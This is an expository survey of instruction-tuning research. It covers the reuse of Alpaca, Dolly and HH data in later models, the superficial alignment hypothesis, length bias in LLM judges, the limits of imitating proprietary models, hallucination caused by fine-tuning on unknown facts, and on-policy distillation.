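The pattern resembles the one from 2023. Examples of precise instructions (such as a required number of words) nearly doubled the model's score for following them but lowered its programming score by ten points. Nearly every dataset helped on some test, so the developers kept at least part of each. Some of the higher averages could be due to the amount of training data, which the added examples as much as doubled. Adding one dataset at a time also can't show how the candidate datasets affect one another.

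The final mixture for the 7-billion-parameter model has about 2.27 million examples, a third of them mathematics problems from OpenThoughts 3. Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated the answers, including those to prompts that people wrote.

Olmo 3's preference pairs also differ from HH's. For the reasoning model, the developers took the chosen reply from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion, without comparing the two. They assumed the larger model's reply would usually be better. The contrast between the two replies mattered more than the quality of the chosen one. Further supervised training on the larger model's replies made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO on the pairs raised its average score on ten tests from 70.1 to 72.7.

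The developers also mixed their data for reinforcement learning. When they trained only on precise instructions, the model got better at following them but worse at open-ended requests. When they added mathematics, programming and general chat, the model improved on precise instructions without getting worse at open-ended requests.

Other researchers have reused the recipe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects models trained on it, uses the version for Olmo 3's ordinary chat model, with 2.1 million demonstrations and then 150,000 preference pairs. About a quarter of the demonstrations are WildChat conversations or examples of using outside tools.

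### What remains of the four datasets

The sources listed for Olmo 3's reasoning data do not include Alpaca, GPT4All, Dolly or HH. Alpaca would have had trouble qualifying because the developers removed examples with non-commercial or unclear licences. They also removed requests to generate images, which the Stanford group had tried to filter out of Alpaca.

The preference data does still include 7,634 prompts from a dataset related to Alpaca, Evol CodeAlpaca, which takes its name from the Code-Alpaca dataset. Tülu's 2023 training mixture similarly used GPT4-Alpaca instead of the original Alpaca.

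HH's prompts have stayed in use longer than its replies, mainly for training models that detect harmful content. *WildGuard* (2024) trained such a model partly on 9,491 prompts from HH and a related Anthropic dataset, using GPT-4 to label which prompts were harmful. Most of the 9,491 were ordinary requests from the helpfulness part of HH, which give the model examples of what not to flag. Olmo 3's safety data draws on WildGuard's training set, so it may include some of HH's prompts, with answers from a newer model.

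*ExpGuard* (2026), which describes a moderation model for specialised fields, also takes only the prompts from HH. Its developers started with 42,537 prompts from HH's harmlessness part, plus another safety dataset that already included some HH prompts. Removing near-duplicates left 6,427 of the prompts taken directly from HH, about 15%. Some of the removed prompts were probably copies of ones in the other dataset, but HH's harmlessness part is likely much less varied than its size suggests.

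## What a small instruction dataset changes in a model

In 2023, Anand and colleagues ran seven reasoning tests on several chat models and the base models behind them. The table pairs each chat model with its base model and shows their average percentages of correct answers. For comparison, text-davinci-003 averaged 75.7%.

| Base model | Tuned model | Before tuning | After tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
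| LLaMA 7B | Alpaca | 61.0 | 62.5 | +1.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | GPT4All (LoRA) | 61.0 | 60.3 | −0.7 |
| GPT-J | Dolly (first version, on Alpaca's data) | 58.4 | 60.1 | +1.7 |
| Pythia 12B | Dolly 2.0 | 58.9 | 58.4 | −0.5 |
| StableLM | StableLM-Tuned-Alpha | 46.1 | 51.3 | +5.2 |

For every model except StableLM, tuning changed the average score by less than two points in either direction. But when asked for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, GPT-J wrote an odd interview transcript before tuning and a proper love letter afterward.

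The tests miss this change because instruction tuning mostly affects what a model writes, and evaluation programs usually score the tests without having the model write anything. All seven tests offer a fixed set of answers. For a question about the capital of France, the program would compute the probability that the model gives to "Paris" and to "Lyon" as the next words, and count the item as correct if "Paris" scores higher. A base model that would have followed the question with four more questions still gets full credit.

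Scores on some individual tests changed more than the averages. Dolly 2.0 scored 11 points lower than Pythia on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, but averaged 1.3 points higher on the other six tests. About two thirds of Alpaca's gain comes from one test of easy science questions, where its score rose from 52.5 to 59.8.

StableLM improved on all seven tests, most of all on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how a described scene continues (41.2 to 53.6). The most likely reason is that its base model was weak. On WinoGrande, where every question has two options, the base scored 50.1, no better than guessing, while LLaMA 7B scored 66.9. Hundreds of thousands of fluent answers can act as a little extra pretraining for such a model. Stability AI later replaced the base with a second version, "addressing previous shortcomings" with better data sources and proportions. The amount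 of tuning data is a less convincing explanation, because GPT4All's 437,605 examples, probably the largest part of StableLM's mixture, did not raise LLaMA's average. Anand and colleagues don't give the sizes of the two StableLM models. If they compared a 3-billion-parameter base with a 7-billion-parameter tuned model, some of the gain came from the difference in size rather than from tuning.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

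In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a general explanation for why tuning on so little data changes a model so much. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to tune it.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples. Four hundred were questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 were wikiHow articles, 150 were stories from Reddit and 50 came from a collection of older language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a uniform style, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that used the first person or had fewer than 1,200 characters.

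Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues also tuned the same LLaMA model on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, and the crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA. This comparison is the most informative because only the tuning data differs.

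Other experiments support the same conclusion. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a 16-fold increase in Stack Exchange examples did not raise ChatGPT's ratings of the replies, while removing the quality filters lowered them by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA's training data had no multi-turn conversations, and the model often went wrong in them. When the researchers added 30 such conversations, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. The test used only ten chats, but 30 examples could hardly have taught the model to hold a conversation from scratch.

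The researchers also found that LIMA's perplexity on unseen Stack Exchange answers got worse during training while its replies got better, so they chose the final version by reading its output. This is another reason to doubt the perplexity test that Nomic AI used to compare GPT4All with Alpaca.

LIMA's results are weaker support for the hypothesis than they first appear. Crowdworkers still preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts, and they admit that the writers had significant contact with those who wrote training prompts. Most importantly, the paper has no tests with right and wrong answers. The tasks are things like giving parenting advice or writing a stand-up routine, where good formatting counts for a lot and crowdworkers can't easily check the rest.

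### Comparing a base and a tuned model token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, studied the effect of tuning by comparing the token probabilities of base and tuned models. They had a tuned model answer a question, always picking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token.

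Across 1,000 questions, the base model ranked the token chosen by the tuned model first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The other 8% or so of tokens mostly related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model would also have chosen the name "Chihuahua" and the figures for its size. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Lin and colleagues found similar patterns in three pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, one tuned with RLHF and two with demonstrations only.

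This is good evidence that the facts in those answers came from pretraining. It doesn't show that the base model would have given nearly the same answers on its own, because at every position the base model was continuing the tuned model's text. If the two models agreed on 77.7% of tokens independently at each position, the chance of agreeing on 20 in a row would be under 1%. One different token can also change everything after it, as when an answer begins with "Sorry" instead of "Sure". The count also gives every token equal weight, although a single wrong digit in a calculation ruins the answer.

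Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without training. They put a system prompt and three carefully styled example answers in front of each question. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their tuned versions on the researchers' own set of 1,000 instructions. Stronger base models evidently need only to be shown the right format to produce decent chat replies, though the test again consisted mostly of open-ended requests.

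### Keeping a fraction of Alpaca

If tuning mostly teaches format, a developer should be able to discard most of Alpaca without losing much. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every Alpaca answer from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5. They trained LLaMA on these with Alpaca's original settings and called the resulting model AlpaGasus. GPT-4 then compared its replies with Alpaca's on four sets of test instructions, seeing each pair in both orders, and preferred AlpaGasus on all four. It also preferred AlpaGasus to a model trained on 9,000 random Alpaca examples, so the selection itself helped.

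Three people then judged 160 pairs of replies from the 13-billion-parameter versions. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won 63, lost 33 and tied 64. The benchmark scores tell a less flattering story. These are for the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Test | 9,000 random examples | AlpaGasus (9,229 selected) | All 52,002 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning (BBH) | 31.9 | 33.8 | 33.0 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 25.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
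| Programming (HumanEval) | 11.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 |

Chen and colleagues point out that AlpaGasus beats full Alpaca on three of the four tests. But each gain is under one point, and the programming gain amounts to less than one of that test's 164 problems. All three gains are smaller than the two-point loss in knowledge. The filter also removed 88% of Alpaca's programming examples, compared with 82% of all examples, and AlpaGasus had no advantage over Alpaca at writing code.

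Models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of the selected examples did worse than the one trained on all 9,229, and about 6,000 were needed to match the model trained on all of Alpaca. The same filter reduced Dolly to 2,996 records, and GPT-4 rated the model trained on them higher than one trained on the full dataset.

*Long Is More for Alignment* tried a much cruder filter, keeping the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. GPT-4 preferred Llama 2 7B tuned on these examples to models trained on full Alpaca, on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT rated highest, or on LIMA's data. Against the LIMA model, the long-answer model won 46.3% of comparisons, lost 28.3% and tied the rest. In a separate study, people preferred it to the full-Alpaca model in 71% of 425 comparisons.

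ChatGPT rated most of these long answers only 3.5, so *AlpaGasus* would have excluded them. Two nearly opposite ways of choosing examples therefore both seemed to improve on the full dataset. That fits the idea that a model can learn a good format from many different small samples, but it makes it hard to attribute the improvement to "quality". GPT-4's known bias toward longer replies could also explain the result for the model trained on long answers.

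### Judges that prefer longer answers

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much length affects AlpacaEval scores by testing one GPT-4 model with three prompts. The model with its standard prompt was the baseline, so it scores 50% by definition. Telling the model to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

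They corrected for this by fitting a formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(model preferred) = σ(*a* + *d* + φ · tanh(Δ/*s*))

Here σ is the logistic function, *a* is the difference in quality between the two models, and *d* adjusts for how hard the instruction is. Δ is the difference in length between the two replies, *s* is the typical size of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so the effect of each extra word shrinks as the gap grows. Setting Δ to zero in the fitted formula gives the win rate for replies of equal length. If *a* and *d* add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.8, the judge prefers the model 60% of the time, but would prefer it only 40% of the time if the replies were equally long.

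With the correction, the GPT-4 model's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous replies, from 0.94 to 0.98. The original Alpaca, whose answers are short, rose from 2.6% to 5.9%. Length therefore accounts for some of its poor score, but it is still far behind GPT-4.

A judge may prefer a longer answer because it is better or just because it is longer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates these explanations by testing judges on padded answers, where the extra length adds nothing, and on truncated ones, where the longer answer is more complete. Three of the judges preferred the padded answers, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. All of these judges nearly always picked a complete answer over a truncated one, so they can tell when extra length adds content,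 but most also favour length that adds nothing.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a narrower task. Four AI judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, compared summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were only about 13 words longer on average. After the researchers made the models rewrite their summaries to a fixed length, the longer summary won 57%. The judges, then forced to pick a winner, changed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs when the summaries swapped places.

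Length could explain part of LIMA's win over Alpaca in 2023, because LIMA's training answers are several times as long and people favour longer answers too. Length is less of a problem for the *AlpaGasus* results from the same year. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, the 13-billion-parameter models trained on full Alpaca and on its 1,000 top-rated examples wrote replies of about the same length.

A model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers might be preferred only because its replies are longer, so the researchers checked this in several ways. GPT-4 preferred its replies to the LIMA model's, which were about as long. The researchers also stopped the full-Alpaca model from ending its replies before 150 tokens, and it still lost. That check is rather unfair, since a model forced to continue past its natural ending tends to ramble. A better check used Mistral 7B and asked for a certain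 number of paragraphs. The full-Alpaca model then averaged 197 tokens and the long-answer model 184, and the judges still preferred the long-answer model.

Length bias therefore can't be the whole explanation. But a model can clearly beat Alpaca and still be far behind a leading model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, the Llama 2 model trained on the longest answers won only 3.2% of comparisons, against 2.7% for the one trained on full Alpaca, even though its replies were three times as long. Training on versions of the same 1,000 answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had rewritten with more detail and better structure raised the win rate to 6.0%.

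### Tests with right answers

The researchers left the school mathematics test GSM8K out of their benchmark results because all their models did badly on it. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) focused on mathematics, programming, multi-step reasoning and precise instructions that a program can check. Its experiments tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples, reaching 10,000 or more for some tasks.

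Accuracy kept rising, roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/*b*)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and *b* is a constant that depends on the model and task. If *b* were 5, ten times as much data would multiply the score by about 1.6. A model that got 20% with 100 examples would get about 32% with 1,000 and 50% with 10,000. Each additional example helps less than the one before, but the gains don't stop at 1,000. The curves were less regular for following instructions, where one of the training sets was Dolly.

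Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with versions tuned on 1,000 examples of each task. They measured accuracy and then asked GPT-4o, with LIMA's own judging prompt, which reply it preferred:

| Test | Correct: LIMA data | Correct: task data | GPT-4o prefers LIMA version | GPT-4o prefers task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
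| Multi-step questions (SubQA) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the LIMA model, which was wrong 85% of the time, apparently because it wrote in a chatty style while the other model gave terse steps. Anyone relying on this judge alone would have concluded that LIMA's data was far better for mathematics.

The researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error to see what models learned from the extra data. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. The two sides therefore agree about format, and most of their disagreement comes from testing different things. LIMA, Lin and colleagues, and the studies of Alpaca's data relied mainly on preferences between open-ended replies, where format matters most.

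The extra examples may still only help a model use reasoning skills it already had. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with one type of question, because the training and test problems came from the same benchmarks. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the matter with a stricter definition. They counted as superficial only what a base model can do after training changes only its output layer. By that standard, mathematical reasoning requires more than superficial changes.

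### Measuring how much tuning adds

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that nothing makes the output layer a natural boundary. They propose measuring how much information someone has to add to a base model to reach a given score:

C(T at score δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

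The program can contain a prompt, training examples or added weights such as a LoRA, all in compressed form. Nobody can compute the minimum program length, so the researchers look for short programs that work, which gives an upper limit on it. On this view, adaptation is superficial if a short program turns a hard task into an easy one.

On their own, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, but a program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much larger ones barely improved on that. Pretraining had clearly supplied most of what the model needed for school mathematics. For comparison, the Alpaca dataset contains megabytes of text.

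The same paper also has evidence for the opposite view. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got at most 58.4% on GSM8K and 49.6% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from the base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. After full post-training, meaning everything its developers did after pretraining, SmolLM3 scored 82.8% and 70.5%. That training included data from both benchmarks, which probably explains some of the increase. Still, gains of more than 20 points are much larger than the point or two that Alpaca added to LLaMA.

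Much of the improvement in reasoning now comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, not from demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) tested the two stages together on OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter base model. A small number of demonstrations that taught only the structure of an answer was enough for the model's reasoning to improve during reinforcement learning. The researchers expect larger base models to need even fewer demonstrations, but they haven't tested this.

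## Imitating a stronger model: what is learned and what is not

In early 2023, many developers expected open models to catch up with commercial ones by imitating them. Alpaca cost under $600, and Taori and colleagues found that it performed about as well as text-davinci-003, the model it imitated. The Vicuna team claimed that their model, a LLaMA model tuned on ShareGPT conversations, had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. If these results held up, anyone could cheaply copy a leading model, and the company that built it would soon lose its advantage.

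Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this by training models to imitate ChatGPT. The models impressed crowdworkers, and they impressed the researchers too until the researchers ran tests with right and wrong answers.

### ChatGPT's style without its accuracy

The researchers used ChatGPT text that people had already posted online. About 50,000 conversations came from ShareGPT, after the researchers removed duplicates and non-English conversations. Another 27,000 replies came from a dataset comparing ChatGPT's answers with human ones, and 10,000 examples came from ChatGPT bots on Discord. The prompts were varied. Measured by BLEU, which scores shared word sequences, the average overlap between a prompt and the most similar other prompt was 8%, compared with 61% for a well-known older instruction dataset.

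"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes tuning GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens of text collected from ChatGPT. About 70 crowdworkers compared the tuned models' replies to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the tuned models' replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The prompts excluded programming because crowdworkers couldn't reliably check the code.

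The researchers also tested the students on MMLU (knowledge), HumanEval (programming) and Natural Questions (short facts found in Wikipedia). Training on more imitation data improved the scores little or not at all, and sometimes lowered them, while using a larger base model steadily raised them. The crowdworkers' ratings also rose with base model size, but soon levelled off as the amount of imitation data grew.

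More data did make the students' replies look more like ChatGPT's. The last column of this table compares ChatGPT with itself, using a second reply to the same prompt:

| Similarity to ChatGPT's reply | Untuned LLaMA | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a list when ChatGPT's does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Contains a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
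| Correlation between the lengths of the replies | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

One prompt asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are reinforcement learning methods. REINFORCE scores an action by the reward that followed it, which varies a lot by chance. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, whose estimate of the expected reward makes training less noisy. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct. The student's answer had the same layout, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but Gudibande and colleagues judged it completely inaccurate. One error was the claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic. A crowdworker who had never studied reinforcement learning would have had little reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

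The evidence that imitation teaches style is stronger than the evidence that it does not improve ability. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, training LLaMA 13B on ShareGPT alone raised its MMLU score by seven points, to 49.3, and improved its programming. The two studies used different versions of ShareGPT and may have run the tests differently, so it is hard to know which result is more typical. Even the more favourable result closed only about a quarter of the gap with GPT-3.5, for which OpenAI reported an MMLU score of 70.

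### Six thousand short answers

Imitation worked much better on a single narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues took ten question-answer pairs from Natural Questions, such as one about who plays the medical examiner on *Hawaii Five-0* (Masi Oka). They showed ChatGPT five pairs at a time and had it write similar ones, with answers of just a few words. Training on 6,000 of these pairs raised the students' scores on Natural Questions, while the much larger collection of conversations lowered them:

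| Model | Untuned | Tuned on ChatGPT conversations | Tuned on 6,000 narrow pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | – | – |

The narrow data closed 36% of the gap between LLaMA 7B and ChatGPT, and 64% of the gap for LLaMA 13B.

The students probably didn't learn many of the tested facts from the 6,000 pairs. The questions range so widely, from pop songs to Olympic hockey, that few of the test answers are likely to have been in the training data. But the test counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference, so a student that has learned to reply in full sentences, as ChatGPT does, may miss a point that "Masi Oka" alone would earn. Answer format therefore probably explains part of the gain from the narrow data and part of the loss from the conversations. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that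 conversational training data conflicts with tests of this kind.

### How imitation can teach a model to make things up

A weak base model would make mistakes about reinforcement learning anyway. But imitation may also make a student more likely to state falsehoods. Leo Gao made this argument in a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, and Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set it out in more detail, following a talk by OpenAI's John Schulman. It applies to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge, and it goes like this:

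1. A training example contains a question about a fact and an answer that states the fact.
2. If the student already knows the fact, training strengthens the link between such questions and what it knows, which is what the developer wants.
3. If the student doesn't know the fact, training still raises the probability of the stated answer. The student may simply memorise that answer, which does little harm.
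4. But developers want a student to generalise from its examples. What generalises here is the habit of stating a specific answer without knowing it.

Developers can't easily remove the harmful examples, because they don't know which facts a base model has learned. The problem is worse when the teacher is a stronger model, since its answers contain many facts the student hasn't learned. The student may also learn to decline questions that it could answer but the teacher couldn't.

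A student model can reach a lower instruction-tuning loss by guessing than by answering "I don't know". Suppose a dataset contains many questions about when obscure composers were born. The teacher gives the correct year for 95% of them and answers "I don't know" for the other 5%. The student can't distinguish between the composers, and it has learned only enough to narrow each birth year to 50 equally likely options. Its average loss is lowest, at about 3.9, when it matches the teacher's answer rates by giving "I don't know" a probability of 5% and each year 1.9%. A student that gave "I don't know" a probability of 90% would have a loss of about 5.9, because it would give the correct year a probability of only 0.2%. Training therefore favours the student that names a year 95% of the time, even though that year is nearly always wrong.

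Gao describes this as guessing the missing information and then acting as confidently as if one had observed it, so a reader can't tell from the student's tone that it has guessed.

One sceptical reader of Goldberg's post pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, models trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than base models or models trained with RLHF. Another replied that the advantage over RLHF held only for the largest model. Those results are also a poor test of Goldberg's argument, because they measured whether a model added information missing from a text it was given, not whether it answered correctly from memory. A third reader asked why training all of a model's weights wouldn't add the missing facts, as pretraining does.

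### Tuning on known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that tuning can add facts, but that it does so slowly and makes the model hallucinate more. They used a base version of Google's PaLM 2 and questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out which answers the model could already produce, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and sampled many answers. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right, which was true of 36% of the questions.

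They then tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. As it learned the unknown ones, it did worse on test questions about other facts. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

where accuracy is a percentage, and K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half of the examples are known and half unknown, a model that has learned all the known ones and a tenth of the unknown ones has a predicted accuracy of 40.1%. Once it has learned them all, this falls to 36.4%.

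The damage was largest when every training fact was new to the model. When training stopped at the best point, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of test questions about facts it had known well before training. After 50 passes through the data, this fell to 55.8%. Alpaca used only three passes, so its students probably learned only a small share of the facts new to them.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". In the dataset with equal shares of known and unknown facts, the model then answered only 58.7% of the test questions, but its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. As a share of all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% and correct ones from 43% to 36%.

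These experiments used short questions and a single model. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested longer answers written by volunteers for Open Assistant. They had GPT-5-mini split the answers into separate claims and write five questions about each factual claim. They then asked the base model, Qwen3 4B, each question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two of the questions got a correct answer and no more than two got a contradictory one. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

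They then made three versions of the training data that differed in the share of known claims. Each version had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The table shows what happened when the tuned models wrote biographies of 500 people:

| Known share of factual claims in training | Share of claims supported by Wikipedia | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
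| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one trained on known claims refused often. This supports Goldberg's argument that a model can learn to refuse when its knowledge runs out if every answer in its training data stays within what it knows, but learns to keep writing if many answers go beyond that. Halving the share of unknown claims left the harm about the same, and the problem evidently occurs even when people write the answers.

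Training on known claims also greatly reduced the total number of correct statements the model made. Training on the base model's own answers, which contain guesses too, was a simpler way to stay within its knowledge, but it didn't help. On the same biographies, 34.0% of that model's claims had support, against 36.0% after ordinary tuning.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence of another cause. They taught small open models the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million facts about realistic names, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points from its peak, while identifiers lowered it by no more than four. If the models had merely learned to guess, both kinds should have done similar harm. The researchers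 conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that have a similar internal representation, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make a model place Milan there too.

They found the same effect with Alpaca's data. After tuning on 15,000 Alpaca examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 79.5% of test questions about facts it already knew. That was 7.4 points below the best result in any of their runs, but only 2.6 points below the untuned model. Training just the attention layers, which move information between tokens, gave an accuracy of 86.0%. In the experiments with separate facts, penalising the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself reduced forgetting from 15 points to about two, and the model still learned the new facts.

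Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model got that question right before tuning. Their results therefore explain how a model loses facts, but provide little evidence about how it handles questions it could never answer, which are the main subject of Goldberg's argument. Both mechanisms probably contribute to hallucination.

The distribution of new facts matters as well as their number. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented people with four attributes, such as a university and a year of birth. When every training example about one attribute was new, accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. Even a small number of new facts did serious damage if the data contained no known facts of the same type. The tuned models paid less attention to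 the person's name in the question. Adding a small amount of known material near the end of training largely repaired this. When a student model is trained to imitate a stronger one, a few answers on a subject entirely new to the student may therefore do more harm than the same number spread over familiar subjects.

### Errors that compound

Imitation also leaves the student unprepared for some of its own mistakes, a weakness unrelated to facts. In training, the student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, but in use it continues its own text. If it makes a mistake the teacher would never make, the training data contains no example of how to go on. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner ends up in.

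Suppose the student goes wrong with probability ε at each token as long as the text so far resembles the teacher's. In the worst case, every token after the first mistake is also bad. The chance that the student has gone wrong by token *t* is at most *t*ε, so for an answer of *L* tokens the expected number of bad tokens is at most

ε + 2ε + … + *L*ε = ε*L*(*L* + 1)/2

If ε is 0.1%, this is about 5 tokens in a 100-token answer and about 500 in a 1,000-token answer. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) also derives a worst-case error that grows with the square of the answer's length.

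This makes the problem minor for Alpaca, whose answers average 65 tokens, but potentially serious for reasoning models, whose answers often run to thousands. In practice, models usually do better than the worst case because they can correct their mistakes, especially if the teacher's text contains such corrections.

### On-policy distillation

The obvious remedy is to train the student on its own text. RLHF and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers both do this, but they usually give one score for a whole reply. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem gets a low score that doesn't show which step was wrong.

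On-policy distillation gets a score for every token from a teacher. ("On-policy" means that the training text comes from the student; ordinary imitation is "off-policy".) The student writes a reply, and the teacher reads it and computes how probable it would have found each token. The score for token *y*ₜ in reply to prompt *x* is

log p_teacher(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) − log p_student(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

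If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the score is −3.0, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is +0.4. The teacher doesn't generate a reply, so it needs only one pass over the student's text.

Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, did the arithmetic but ignored the fact that the ice would melt. The teacher, a model with 235 billion parameters, gave the worst scores to the tokens where the mistaken reasoning began. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed naturally from the preceding tokens.

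The method was not new. In an experiment from *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), the teacher and student were the same size, and only the teacher had trained on school mathematics. The teacher scored 20.5% and the student started at 14.4%, but after distillation the student did better than the teacher. It became a standard technique for large chat models in 2025, partly because of a comparison in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Qwen's developers took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on a teacher's text and improved it in two ways:

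| Training | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results with a tenth of the GPU hours. That figure presumably leaves out the compute needed to train the teacher first, so the comparison somewhat overstates the savings.

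Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result. It tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples from OpenThoughts 3, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised its score to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with the teacher's text alone would have taken about 2 million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computation. It extrapolated this estimate from the earlier part of the curve and did not train such a model.

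Work from 2026 is more mixed. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* combined the skills of several teachers in one student and found that training on the teachers' text worked about as well, if the developers chose the settings carefully. This may be easier when the teachers and the student come from the same base model, since the student is less likely to stray far from the teachers' text.

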